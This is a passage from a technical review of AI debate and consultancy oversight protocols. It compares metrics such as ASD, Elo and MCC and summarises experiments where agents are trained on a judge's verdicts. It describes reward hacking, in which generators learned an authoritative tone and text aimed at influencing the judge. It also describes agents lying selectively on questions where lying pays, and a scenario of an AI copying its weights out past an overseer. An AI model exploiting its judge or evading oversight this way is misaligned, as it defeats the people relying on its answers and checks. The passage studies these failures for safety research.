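School mathematics is also an easy test. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest harder material such as FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where debaters might use formal verification. They also recommend examining a protocol's worst ASD as well as its average, since an overseer may need to prevent rare but disastrous actions.

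For the agents, they recommend reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Elasky and colleagues used much stronger models in their 2026 experiments, but they measured macro-F1 and assigned no false answers, so their results can't substitute for repeating the ASD experiment with newer models.

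## When do these metrics agree, and when do they rank protocols differently?

Accuracy, win rates, Elo ratings and ASD all summarise how a judge responds to an agent defending a true answer and to one defending a false answer. Some are the same measurement on different scales, while others can rank the same protocols in opposite orders. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that ASD is equivalent to a measure of judge score in simultaneous debate but not in consultancy. The conversions below test that claim using algebra from the papers' definitions, and the papers don't report these results. The examples are invented unless a source is named.

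### One number behind the debate metrics

In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, suppose the judge picks the true answer with probability p and also states p as her confidence in it. Three metrics then follow from p:

accuracy = p

gap between correct and incorrect Elo ratings = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

log ASD = ln(p / (1 − p))

The second line comes from solving the Elo formula for the gap, with p as the probability that the copy defending the truth beats the copy defending the falsehood. The third holds because the judge gives the true answer probability p and the false one 1 − p. All three metrics rise with p. When p is 0.76, the odds on the truth are about 3.2 to 1, the Elo gap is about 200 points and the log ASD is about 1.15. The Elo gap is always about 174 times the log ASD.

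In 2024, Khan and colleagues' model judges were 76% accurate. Their human judges were 88% accurate, which converts to a gap of about 346 points and a log ASD of about 1.99.

An agent's overall rating has no such conversion, because it comes from matches against other models. Only an experiment can show whether it rises with judge accuracy. The two rose together in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories hidden from the judges. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post, found no positive relationship when seven debaters argued about school mathematics before four judges.

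### When stated confidence and verdicts come apart

The conversions assume that the judge's stated probabilities match how often she picks each answer. Suppose a judge is right in 76% of debates but always reports 98% confidence. Her accuracy is still 76%, and the Elo gap is still 200 points because ratings use only verdicts. But her average log ASD is (0.76 − 0.24) × ln(0.98/0.02), or about 2.02 instead of 1.15. A protocol could therefore score higher on ASD just by making its judge more confident.

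Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge. It sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict.

Averaging over questions can also make the metrics rank protocols differently, even if the judge's confidence is accurate. The logarithm gives extra weight to near-certainty, so a few very confident verdicts can outweigh many slightly wrong ones. The Brier ASD avoids this in simultaneous debate. It equals 4p − 2, where p is the judge's probability on the truth, so its average always ranks protocols in the same order as the average of p.

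### What accuracy measures in consultancy

In consultancy, the metrics depend on two numbers: how often the judge sides with an honest consultant (a) and with a dishonest one (b). With each role assigned half the time:

accuracy = ½ + (a − b)/2

overall win rate = (a + b)/2

The difference a − b is the consultant's honest advantage in win rate. Accuracy therefore measures this advantage, on a scale where 50% means none. The overall win rate measures only how often the judge believes the consultant, so adding ten points to both a and b raises it by ten points but leaves accuracy unchanged.

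Debate follows the same rule. If the honest side wins a share p of debates, the dishonest side wins 1 − p. The difference is 2p − 1, so accuracy is again one half plus half the difference. Khan and colleagues' results for debate and consultancy are therefore directly comparable. With model judges, an honest agent won 52 percentage points more often than a dishonest one in debate and 8 points more often in consultancy. With human judges, the difference was 76 points in debate and 56 in consultancy.

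The two formulas can also be solved for a and b. If a consultant wins 90% of sessions and the judge is 54% accurate, then a = 0.90 + 0.54 − 0.50, or 94%, and b = 0.90 − 0.54 + 0.50, or 86%. In Khan and colleagues' consultancy results, accuracy fell as the consultants' win rate rose. When they fitted a line to these results, they added the extreme case of a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy.

### Is accuracy the wrong metric for consultancy?

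Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that earlier papers were wrong to compare consultancy with debate on accuracy, because accuracy and ASD differ in consultancy. The algebra supports only part of this argument, because accuracy and honest advantage must rank the two protocols in the same order if the experimenter assigns both roles equally often and scores the agent by whether it wins.

The same is true of stated probabilities on a linear scale. If t and f are again the judge's probabilities for the defended answer when it is true and when it is false, random roles give an average probability on the truth of ½ + (t − f)/2. The literal reading of the paper's Brier formula makes the ASD 2(t − f), so:

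average probability on the truth = (ASD + 2)/4

On that reading, the published scores convert to average probabilities of 0.57 to 0.59 for consultancy, 0.81 for both one-sided argument and the unaided judge, and 0.84 to 0.86 for debate. These averages rank the protocols in the same order as the ASDs. If the experimenters scored each run separately instead, this conversion doesn't hold for the one-sided protocols.

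With log scoring, the metrics can rank protocols differently, because log ASD depends on the ratio of t to f. The judge puts an average probability of 65% on the truth in a consultancy with t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, and 60% in one with t = 0.4 and f = 0.2. The second consultancy has the higher log ASD, 0.69 compared with 0.41, so the ranking reverses.

The metrics can also differ when the judge gives yes/no verdicts. Suppose she gives the consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. If she always picks the likelier answer, she sides with every consultant and is right half the time, although the log ASD is 0.29. The metrics differ because they correspond to different rewards. An agent rewarded only for winning would earn the same whether or not it was honest, but an agent rewarded with the logarithm of the judge's probability would earn 0.29 more by being honest.

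Open roles are the remaining case. If the agent chooses the true answer on a share c of questions, accuracy becomes:

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

Accuracy tracks a − b only when c is one half. Otherwise, a change in the agent can change accuracy even if the judge stays the same.

### Deferring to the model

Recent experiments show that human judges can struggle to be more accurate than a judge who trusts every answer the agent gives. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, before answering. The model was right 75% of the time on its own. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different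 from the model alone.

In the extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. The protocol therefore looks better when scored by accuracy on the model's errors than by overall accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they exchanged few or no messages with the model. One likely reason is that they answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

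Such a team can be accurate without giving the model any new reason to be honest. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so they are right 65% of the time alone. The model is right on 75%, regardless of what the person knows. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, the team is right on the 30% the person knows and 75% of the rest, or 82.5%. But the person then accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones, so being right raises the model's win rate by only 30 percentage points. The advantage would be the same if the person answered alone and the model won whenever its answer matched (2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30). As questions get harder and the person knows fewer answers, the advantage shrinks towards zero, while the team's accuracy stays at or above the model's 75%.

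### Real protocols whose win rates moved in opposite directions

Data from Elasky and colleagues (2026) show the difference between approval and honest advantage. They measured how a judge's approval of right and wrong solutions changed when she saw a critic's first assessment as well as the solution. The fourth column below is half the difference between the two changes, which by the formula above is how much accuracy would change if half the solutions were right. All values are in percentage points.

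| Agent and judge | Approval of right solutions | Approval of wrong solutions | Half the difference | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | +18.4 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | +16.4 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +12.4 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +2.0 | +2.3 |

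The last two columns are close for every pair and rank the pairs in the same order, although macro-F1 isn't calculated from the difference in approval rates. The agent's win rate, which is its overall approval rate, would have given very different results. Assuming the agents' solutions were right as often as when they worked alone, overall approval fell by about 8 points for the main Qwen pair, stayed level for the Gemini pair and rose by about 24 points for the Opus pair, even though the critic made being right more rewarding in all three.

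Without the critic, the Opus judge rejected many correct solutions, so the critic helped mostly by persuading it to accept them. The other two successful judges had approved too many wrong solutions. A useful protocol can therefore raise or lower the agent's win rate, depending on which mistakes the judge made before.

These approval rates compare right solutions to some problems with wrong solutions to others, whereas ASD compares two runs on the same question. The problems were the same with and without the critic, so their difficulty is less likely to explain the changes in approval rates.

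An effect can also be statistically significant on macro-F1 but not on accuracy. The second consultant lowered the weaker Qwen judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points (p = 0.003), but the 2.4-point fall in its accuracy was not significant (p = 0.087).

### Seven invented protocols on every metric

The next table scores seven invented protocols on 100 questions each. The brackets show t and f for consultancy, and the judge's probability on the truth for debate. "Accuracy" and "win rate" assume random roles and a judge who picks each answer with the probability she states for it. "Yes/no accuracy" assumes she always picks the answer she rates more likely. "Open accuracy" assumes an agent that chooses the true answer on 90% of questions. Only debates have an Elo gap, calculated from the accuracy column.

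| Protocol | Accuracy | Yes/no accuracy | Open accuracy | Win rate | Elo gap | Average log ASD | Questions with positive ASD | Worst ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong debate (0.76) | 76% | 100% | 76% | 50% | 200 | 1.15 | 100 | 1.15 |
| Steady debate (0.62) | 62% | 100% | 62% | 50% | 87 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Debate that fails on ten questions (0.73 on 90, 0.05 on 10) | 66% | 90% | 66% | 50% | 117 | 0.60 | 90 | −3.00 |
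| Debate that works on ten questions (0.9999 on 10, 0.38 on 90) | 44% | 10% | 44% | 50% | −42 | 0.47 | 10 | −0.50 |
| Consultancy, believing judge (0.8, 0.6) | 60% | 50% | 76% | 70% | – | 0.29 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Consultancy, doubting judge (0.4, 0.2) | 60% | 50% | 44% | 30% | – | 0.69 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Judge who always trusts (1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge who always trusts has the highest win rate and open accuracy, although her agent gains nothing from honesty. The strong debate leads on accuracy, Elo gap and ASD. Below it, the order depends on the metric. Consultancy with the doubting judge is second on average log ASD, ahead of the remaining debates, but is tied for fourth on accuracy. The two consultancies have the same accuracy and difference between t and f, but one has more than twice the log ASD of the other.

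The debate that works on ten questions is the most misleading case. Its average ASD of 0.47 is almost as high as the steady debate's, but on 90 of the 100 questions the agent does better by lying. The ten nearly certain verdicts, each with an ASD of about 9.2, outweigh the other 90. Accuracy shows the problem because each question can add at most one percentage point to it.

In simultaneous debate, if the judge picks the likelier answer, yes/no accuracy is the fraction of questions on which honesty earns a higher score than dishonesty, because the ASD is positive exactly when p is above one half. This doesn't hold for consultancy: in the two consultancies above, honesty earns the higher score on every question, but yes/no accuracy is 50% in both.

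### When the average hides questions where lying pays

The debate that fails on ten questions has an ASD of +1 on 90 questions and −3 on the other ten. Its average is (90 × 1 − 10 × 3) / 100, or +0.6, higher than the steady debate's +0.5. It also has higher accuracy and a larger Elo gap.

Under both protocols, an agent that had to be either always honest or always dishonest would score higher by being honest. But a trained model may learn to be honest on some kinds of question and lie on others. If it lied on only the ten failing questions, it would score 0.3 higher on average than if it were always honest. Under the steady debate, it would gain nothing by lying on any question.

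The average ASD also poorly predicts how often the agent will lie. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' model of the agent's choice, with a temperature of 0.1, an average ASD of 0.6 implies that the agent lies on about one question in 400. Applying the same model to each of the 100 questions separately implies that the agent is almost always honest on 90 of them and almost always lies on the other ten, so it lies about one time in ten overall.

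The share of questions with a positive ASD shows that the protocol fails on a tenth of them, but it counts a loss of 0.01 the same as a loss of 3. The worst ASD shows how strong the incentive to lie can get, but not how many questions create that incentive. Reporting both beside the average would distinguish a protocol with many trivial failures from one with a few severe ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give an example of a severe failure, in which a single piece of vulnerable code gets past the overseer and lets an AI copy its own weights out of the developer's systems.

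### Noise in the worst cases

Even averages can be too noisy to rank protocols. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that run continuously, reports that differences between single benchmark scores are often within noise, and discusses confidence intervals as a remedy. Elasky and colleagues calculated that their experiment, with nearly 1,000 problems, would reliably detect only macro-F1 changes of at least 3.3 and 4.6 points in the two pairs where debate made no significant difference.

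Estimates of the worst cases are even noisier, and they are also biased. Suppose the true ASD is +1 on all 100 questions, but random variation in the arguments and verdicts gives each estimate a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 16 questions will appear to have a negative ASD, as if the protocol rewarded lying on them, and the lowest estimate will be around −1.5. The lowest estimate usually has a large negative error, so adding more questions makes the apparent worst case worse.

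Running each question 16 times and averaging would reduce the standard error to 0.25. The lowest estimate would then be around +0.4, and a question with a true ASD of −3 would stand out. Using one set of runs to find the worst questions and fresh runs to measure their ASD would remove the bias from selecting the worst results. An average over the worst tenth of questions, measured the same way, would also vary less than the single lowest value.

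Repeated runs don't remove errors that recur every time. If a judge always prefers whichever answer appears first, a question can look like a severe failure with the answers in one order and a great success in the other, so the experimenter has to average both orders before looking for the worst cases.

The test may also miss the worst questions. If lying earns a higher reward than honesty on 1% of the questions an agent will face, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Even if honesty earns the higher reward on all 100, the true share of questions that reward lying could plausibly be as high as 3%.

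## Does the honest side's advantage grow as agents become more persuasive?

Developers want oversight protocols for agents stronger than any they can test today, so how a protocol's score changes as agents improve may matter more than the score itself. Suppose judges are 80% accurate under protocol X and 74% accurate under protocol Y. Each 100-point rise in the agents' Elo rating lowers accuracy by two percentage points under X and raises it by two under Y. After a 150-point rise, accuracy is 77% under both protocols, and beyond that Y is better. When roles are assigned at random, the honest advantage in win rate rises and falls with accuracy, so more persuasive agents would gain less from telling the truth under X and more under Y.

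The simplest way to estimate such a slope is to compare agents of different skill without training any of them on the judge's verdicts. Two research teams did this in 2024 and reached different conclusions about how strong the trend is.

### Making a debater more persuasive without training it

Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' skill with two methods for making arguments more persuasive. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo, which can't see the story, reads each one beside a dummy reply that only asserts the opposite. The draft that makes GPT-4-Turbo most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate. In critique-and-refinement, another model writes several criticisms of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picks the most helpful, and the debater revises its argument.

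Neither best-of-N nor critique-and-refinement uses an answer key, and both work the same way for true and false answers. Like training, best-of-N favours arguments the judge approves of, but it can only choose among arguments the model would already write. It raised ratings more than critique-and-refinement did, although GPT-4-Turbo's gains levelled off at about 16 drafts. The choice of language model mattered more than either aid.

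### Debaters improved more on the true side

Debaters in the tournament had higher ratings when they defended the true answer than when they defended a false one, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate in debates between higher-rated debaters. Because the questions were new, this link can't come from a debater's luck with particular tournament questions.

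A debater can get better at arguing both the honest and the dishonest side while the gap between them widens, as the invented ratings below show. A growing gap therefore doesn't mean that skilled debaters are worse at lying.

| Debater | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Gap | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0 | −50 | 50 | 57% |
| Stronger | 200 | 100 | 100 | 64% |

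The stronger debater is 150 points better at defending false answers and 200 points better at defending true ones. If it lies while the weaker debater tells the truth, it has a 100-point lead and wins 64% of the debates. The higher accuracy in self-play therefore depends on the honest side being as skilled as its opponent.

The upward trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. Human judges were less accurate when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo debated than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But each experiment used different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in question difficulty.

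### Consultants improved more on the false side

In consultancy, best-of-N had the opposite effect. As the number of drafts rose, consultants defending false answers gained on those defending true ones, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. Selecting among drafts could therefore improve the false arguments more, partly by giving the model a chance to try deceptive approaches.

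Because win rates can't exceed 100%, the same pattern could appear without any special talent for deception. Suppose a judge sides with a truthful consultant 90% of the time and with a dishonest one 60% of the time, which makes her 65% accurate. If better arguments halve the consultant's failure rate in both cases, the win rates rise to 95% and 80%. Her accuracy falls to 57.5%, and the consultant's advantage from honesty falls from 30 points to 15. This can't happen in self-play debate, where the two win rates always add up to 100%.

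The RLHF explanation also doesn't account for why debate gave a different result, since the debaters were trained in the same way and selection should have had as much room to improve their lies. A likely reason is that a dishonest debater faces an opponent who is improving too. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the human judges' consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or there is none, but in a debate the opponent can quote any that exists.

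The main problem in debate was that the honest side often quoted evidence poorly. This contributed to 67% of the human judges' errors, so better debaters could have raised accuracy considerably.

Some evidence suggests that lying became harder as a debate went on. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence in the dishonest side's drafts fell from round to round, while its confidence in the honest side's drafts rose. But extra rounds didn't make its final verdicts more accurate, and weaker judges did worse after the second round. The benefit of debate may therefore come mostly from seeing both sides' evidence, as Arnesen and colleagues' comparison of debate with double consultancy also suggests.

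### A weaker trend across more tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran a smaller tournament that covered more kinds of questions. The debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four drafts. Each wrote only an opening argument. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, drawn equally from the datasets.

All five debaters had higher ratings when they defended the true answer. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's overall rating. On tasks where the judge could see everything, there was no clear trend. Judge accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings on the hidden-article tasks but varied little on the others. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when they can't look up the information themselves. The 2024 Alignment Forum experiment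 on school mathematics, where nothing was hidden from the judge, also found no positive relationship.

Using Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge gave broadly similar results, though it rated Gemma 7B relatively higher. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect weakly promising for debate and warn that the stronger trend Khan and colleagues found may not hold on tasks other than QuALITY.

But their tournament could easily have missed a moderate trend. Five debaters form ten pairs, so 512 contests would give each pair about 51 if divided evenly. A win rate based on 51 contests has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, ran about 23,000 debates, since each of their 40 matches covered 291 questions twice, with the sides swapped.

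In a separate comparison, choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but didn't significantly improve judge accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with a strong trend. Kenton and colleagues call this result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because best-of-N is meant to stand in for training. Choosing from four drafts selects much less strongly than choosing from 16 or 32, as some of Khan and colleagues' debaters did, so a larger test might find an effect.

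### Can the slope predict what stronger agents will do?

Both tournaments had fewer independent data points than debaters. Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters came from four language models, and two of Kenton and colleagues' five were versions of Gemini Pro 1.5. Models also differ in more than persuasiveness. For example, a stronger model may understand the story better and find more relevant passages.

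Khan and colleagues' analysis of the arguments supports this concern. Within each family of models, stronger debaters used more quotations that the software had verified, and weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when it saw only quotations than when it saw quotations and arguments together. It did worst with arguments alone. The advantage of honesty may therefore have grown because skilled debaters found better evidence in a text that favours the true answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Their slope is weak evidence about questions where the judge has no verified quotations.

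Models trained to be honest may concede when assigned a false answer, which makes debate look better than it would with capable liars. But conceding lowers a debater's overall rating, so it doesn't readily explain why the advantage grew with the rating. If weaker debaters conceded more often, the advantage would tend to shrink as ratings rose. An agent that learned to lie well could improve mostly at defending false answers, which would raise its overall rating while shrinking its honest advantage. Neither tournament included models that developers had trained to deceive.

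Another source of doubt is that GPT-4-Turbo had several roles in Khan and colleagues' main experiment. It selected the drafts, determined the ratings and gave the verdicts used to calculate accuracy. When GPT-4-Base selected the drafts instead, accuracy fell and its link with debater skill weakened. That comparison reused the ratings from the original tournament, which may not have fitted debaters with a different selector, but it suggests that arguments chosen to persuade one model may help another judge less. Accuracy still rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on using the same model for selection and judging.

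Finally, the strongest debaters in both tournaments used the same language model as the main judge. Apart from the debaters' access to the hidden text, the main results therefore cover agents only up to the judge's level of ability, while scalable oversight is concerned with agents that exceed it. The results with weaker judges do include debaters more capable than the judge, but only by the difference in ability between the models of the time.

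Even if honest advantage rose steadily, accuracy would rise by less and less. In self-play, widening the Elo gap between the true and false sides from 200 to 400 points raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the next 200 Elo points add only six. Kenton and colleagues noted that accuracy in Khan and colleagues' results may have risen less among the strongest debaters. Khan and colleagues' best debaters brought the model judge to only 76% accuracy, far below the 92.5% it reached by reading the story, so any levelling-off there would have started too far below the ceiling to be caused by it.

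### Did later studies find the same slope?

Later studies have tested parts of the question but don't clearly confirm that accuracy rises with the debaters' skill. The closest test is by Engels and colleagues, who in 2025 had 13 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o, act as debaters and judges. They gave each model one rating for debating, based on how often the judge chose wrongly, and another for judging. They then compared both with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks chatbots by which answers users prefer.

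The debating ratings stayed roughly flat as general capability rose, so judges were right about as often with strong debaters as with weak ones. The judging ratings rose on three of the four datasets and were mostly flat on BoolQ. Engels and colleagues say they expected flat debating ratings because the debaters oppose each other. They consider the result promising because a specialised judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive agents.

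One of the datasets was QuALITY, where Khan and colleagues had found a clear rise. But the studies measured skill differently, and a model with a high Chatbot Arena rating may not be good at persuading a debate judge. Engels and colleagues also used only 20 questions from each dataset, so one judge's accuracy with one debater could be off by as much as 22 percentage points in either direction. Combining the judges reduces this error only partly, because they all faced the same 20 questions. The result doesn't suggest that stronger debaters overwhelm the judge, but accuracy could still rise or fall modestly as debaters improve.

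For consultancy, Rahman and colleagues compared strong and weak consultants on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. GPT-4o judged more accurately with the stronger consultant, the opposite of what Khan and colleagues found, while the other judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was swayed about equally by both. The two studies may differ because a stronger model knows more about these subjects, whereas best-of-N makes a consultant more persuasive without adding to its knowledge. Both judges' accuracy still dropped sharply when a consultant was confidently wrong, but was steadier in debate.

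The 2026 experiments used much stronger agents but weren't designed to measure how the honest side's advantage changes as agents become more persuasive. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for every debate, so they could compare judges but not debaters. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped their three most capable pairs of models, but the pairs differed in agent, judge and sometimes task. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared ASD with persuasive skill, but their slopes come from only five agent set-ups, too few to settle the question.

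Elasky and colleagues cite an earlier result that helps explain why the slope could be positive or negative. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were also better critics. Debate should work better with stronger agents if critics improve faster than answers become harder to criticise. If critics improve more slowly, the judge will find it harder to catch a stronger agent's errors, even when the opponent is equally strong.

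## What happens to the scores when agents are trained to win the judge's verdict?

All the slopes above compare models that already existed. Training agents on the judge's verdicts tests a protocol's incentives more directly, because the agents can respond to them. If the protocol rewards truth, agents should give true answers more often as training goes on, and the judge's approval should rise only because the answers improve. If approval keeps rising while the answers get worse, the agents have found an easier way to win, which researchers call reward hacking.

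### What to plot during training

The basic plot has curves for the agent's reward, its true accuracy, and the gap between them. The experimenter needs an answer key to plot accuracy and the gap, but must keep the key out of the training signal.

Suppose a share c of the agent's answers are right, and the judge approves a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones. If the agent earns 1 for each approval:

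reward = c × a + (1 − c) × b

reward − accuracy = (1 − c) × b − c × (1 − a)

The gap is therefore the share of answers that the judge wrongly approves minus the share she wrongly rejects. In the invented example below, training starts from the top row and could lead to any of the other three rows.

| State of training | Right answers (c) | Right answers approved (a) | Wrong answers approved (b) | Reward | Gap, points | Judge accuracy | MCC |
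|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% | +6 | 82% | 0.62 |
| Agent gets better at the task | 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 0 | 85% | 0.60 |
| Agent exploits the judge | 55% | 95% | 80% | 88% | +33 | 61% | 0.23 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 70% | 50% | 10% | 38% | −32 | 62% | 0.38 |

The reward rises both when the agent improves and when it exploits the judge, so a higher reward doesn't show which happened. Judge accuracy falls to about 61% whether the agent or the critic exploits the judge, although the agent's answers get worse in one case and better in the other. The sign of the gap distinguishes those two cases. But the gap can be zero even when the judge makes mistakes. When the agent gets better at the task in this example, the judge wrongly approves 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 7.5%, and these errors cancel out in the gap.

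The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With r for the reward, its standard formula simplifies to:

MCC = (a − b) × √(c(1 − c) / (r(1 − r)))

MCC is a − b, the agent's advantage from being right, rescaled to account for how often the agent is right and how often the judge approves. When reward equals accuracy, MCC equals a − b.

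### Early training with assigned answers

The first attempts trained debaters to defend assigned answers about stories hidden from the judge. Arnesen and colleagues report that Radhakrishnan's attempt, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not significantly improve judge accuracy, but they found a gain in their own 2024 attempt.

The debater started as Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's value was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's answer. Direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two texts, then trained the debater to favor the more valuable speech. Two rounds of this training each added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. Neither round used the answer key to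 decide which speech was better.

The debater's win rate against other saved versions of itself rose from 31% before this training to 67% after it. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by four percentage points (p < 0.000001). Consultants also became more persuasive, and the judge sided with them about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but judge accuracy with consultants showed no clear trend.

Debaters trained on the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 41% of debates against debaters trained on the confidence itself. So although the log score is suited to measuring a judge's probabilities, using it as a training reward produced slightly less persuasive debaters.

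Training also changed how debaters and consultants used quotes. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from their first.

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned to argue well or only to persuade the judge used in training by showing their speeches to a second judge, GPT-4o, that was not used in training. Across saved versions of the agents, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that debaters learned arguments that also work on other judges, while some of what consultants learned worked mainly on the judge used in training.

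These figures may overstate the contrast. The debaters' win rates spanned 36 points and the consultants' only about 14, and the same amount of random variation lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. Two judges can also share a weakness, and an agent that exploits it would pass the transfer check.

The experimenters assigned the answers, so this training could make a debater more persuasive on both sides but couldn't make it choose the true side more often. The four-point gain shows that better debaters helped the judge, but not that an agent free to choose its answer would become more honest.

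### Training an agent that chooses its own answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test closer to ordinary training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The generator writes its own solution and a critic attacks it, so the generator is not required to defend a wrong answer.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles, while the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the experimenters kept half of them for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself, and the generator started slightly below that but soon passed it.

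The experiment compared three sources of reward: the judge reading only the solution, the judge reading the solution and a critique, and an automatic check against the answer key. Training with the answer key gives an approximate upper limit, because judge errors can't affect the generator's reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward keeps rising |
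| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays roughly level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate's peak was 2.1 points higher than the judge-only peak, which closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge-only peak and the answer-key result. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is better, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also pools four debate runs, with different word limits and prompts, and compares them with three judge-only runs.

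The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then. In the judge-only runs, MCC fell steadily while reward rose, as in the table's invented example of an agent exploiting the judge. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Debate's accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps. The experimenters tested whether the players were still learning by matching saved versions of the generator against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The win rate in self-play can't show this, because it can stay stable while both players improve equally fast. The generator improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and neither made consistent progress after that. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stopped short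 of the answer-key result.

Debate also trained more slowly than the judge-only setup. To keep the two-player game stable, it used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. This could explain part of the delay in exploitation, since the agent had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. A judge-only run on the slower schedule would show how much of the delay it explains.

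### What the generator learned without a critic

In the judge-only runs, the generator learned tactics that won approval without improving the mathematics, such as an authoritative tone and text meant to influence the judge directly. One tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

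Testing on new problems doesn't reveal that an agent has learned to exploit the judge unless the experimenter has the answers. When a judge supplied the reward, reward on unseen problems stayed close to reward on training problems, much closer than when the reward came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because exploiting a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, since the judge makes similar errors on many questions while each problem needs its own mathematics. In runs with only a fifth of the training data, exploitation appeared sooner.

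Two attempts to prevent it without a critic failed. Asking the generator for short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and sped up the decline. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the preferred one led to faster exploitation than showing her one. The second result comes from a preliminary experiment, but it qualifies the benefit that Arnesen and colleagues found in side-by-side comparison. Comparing two texts can help a judge choose between existing arguments without protecting her from agents that learn what she prefers.

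### When the reward overrides the prompt

The strongest evidence that the reward shaped the agents' behaviour comes from runs in which Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than in the normal runs but rose during training to a similar peak, with or without a critic. Ignoring the instruction and solving the problem seems to have been easier than making a wrong answer convincing. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop so easily.

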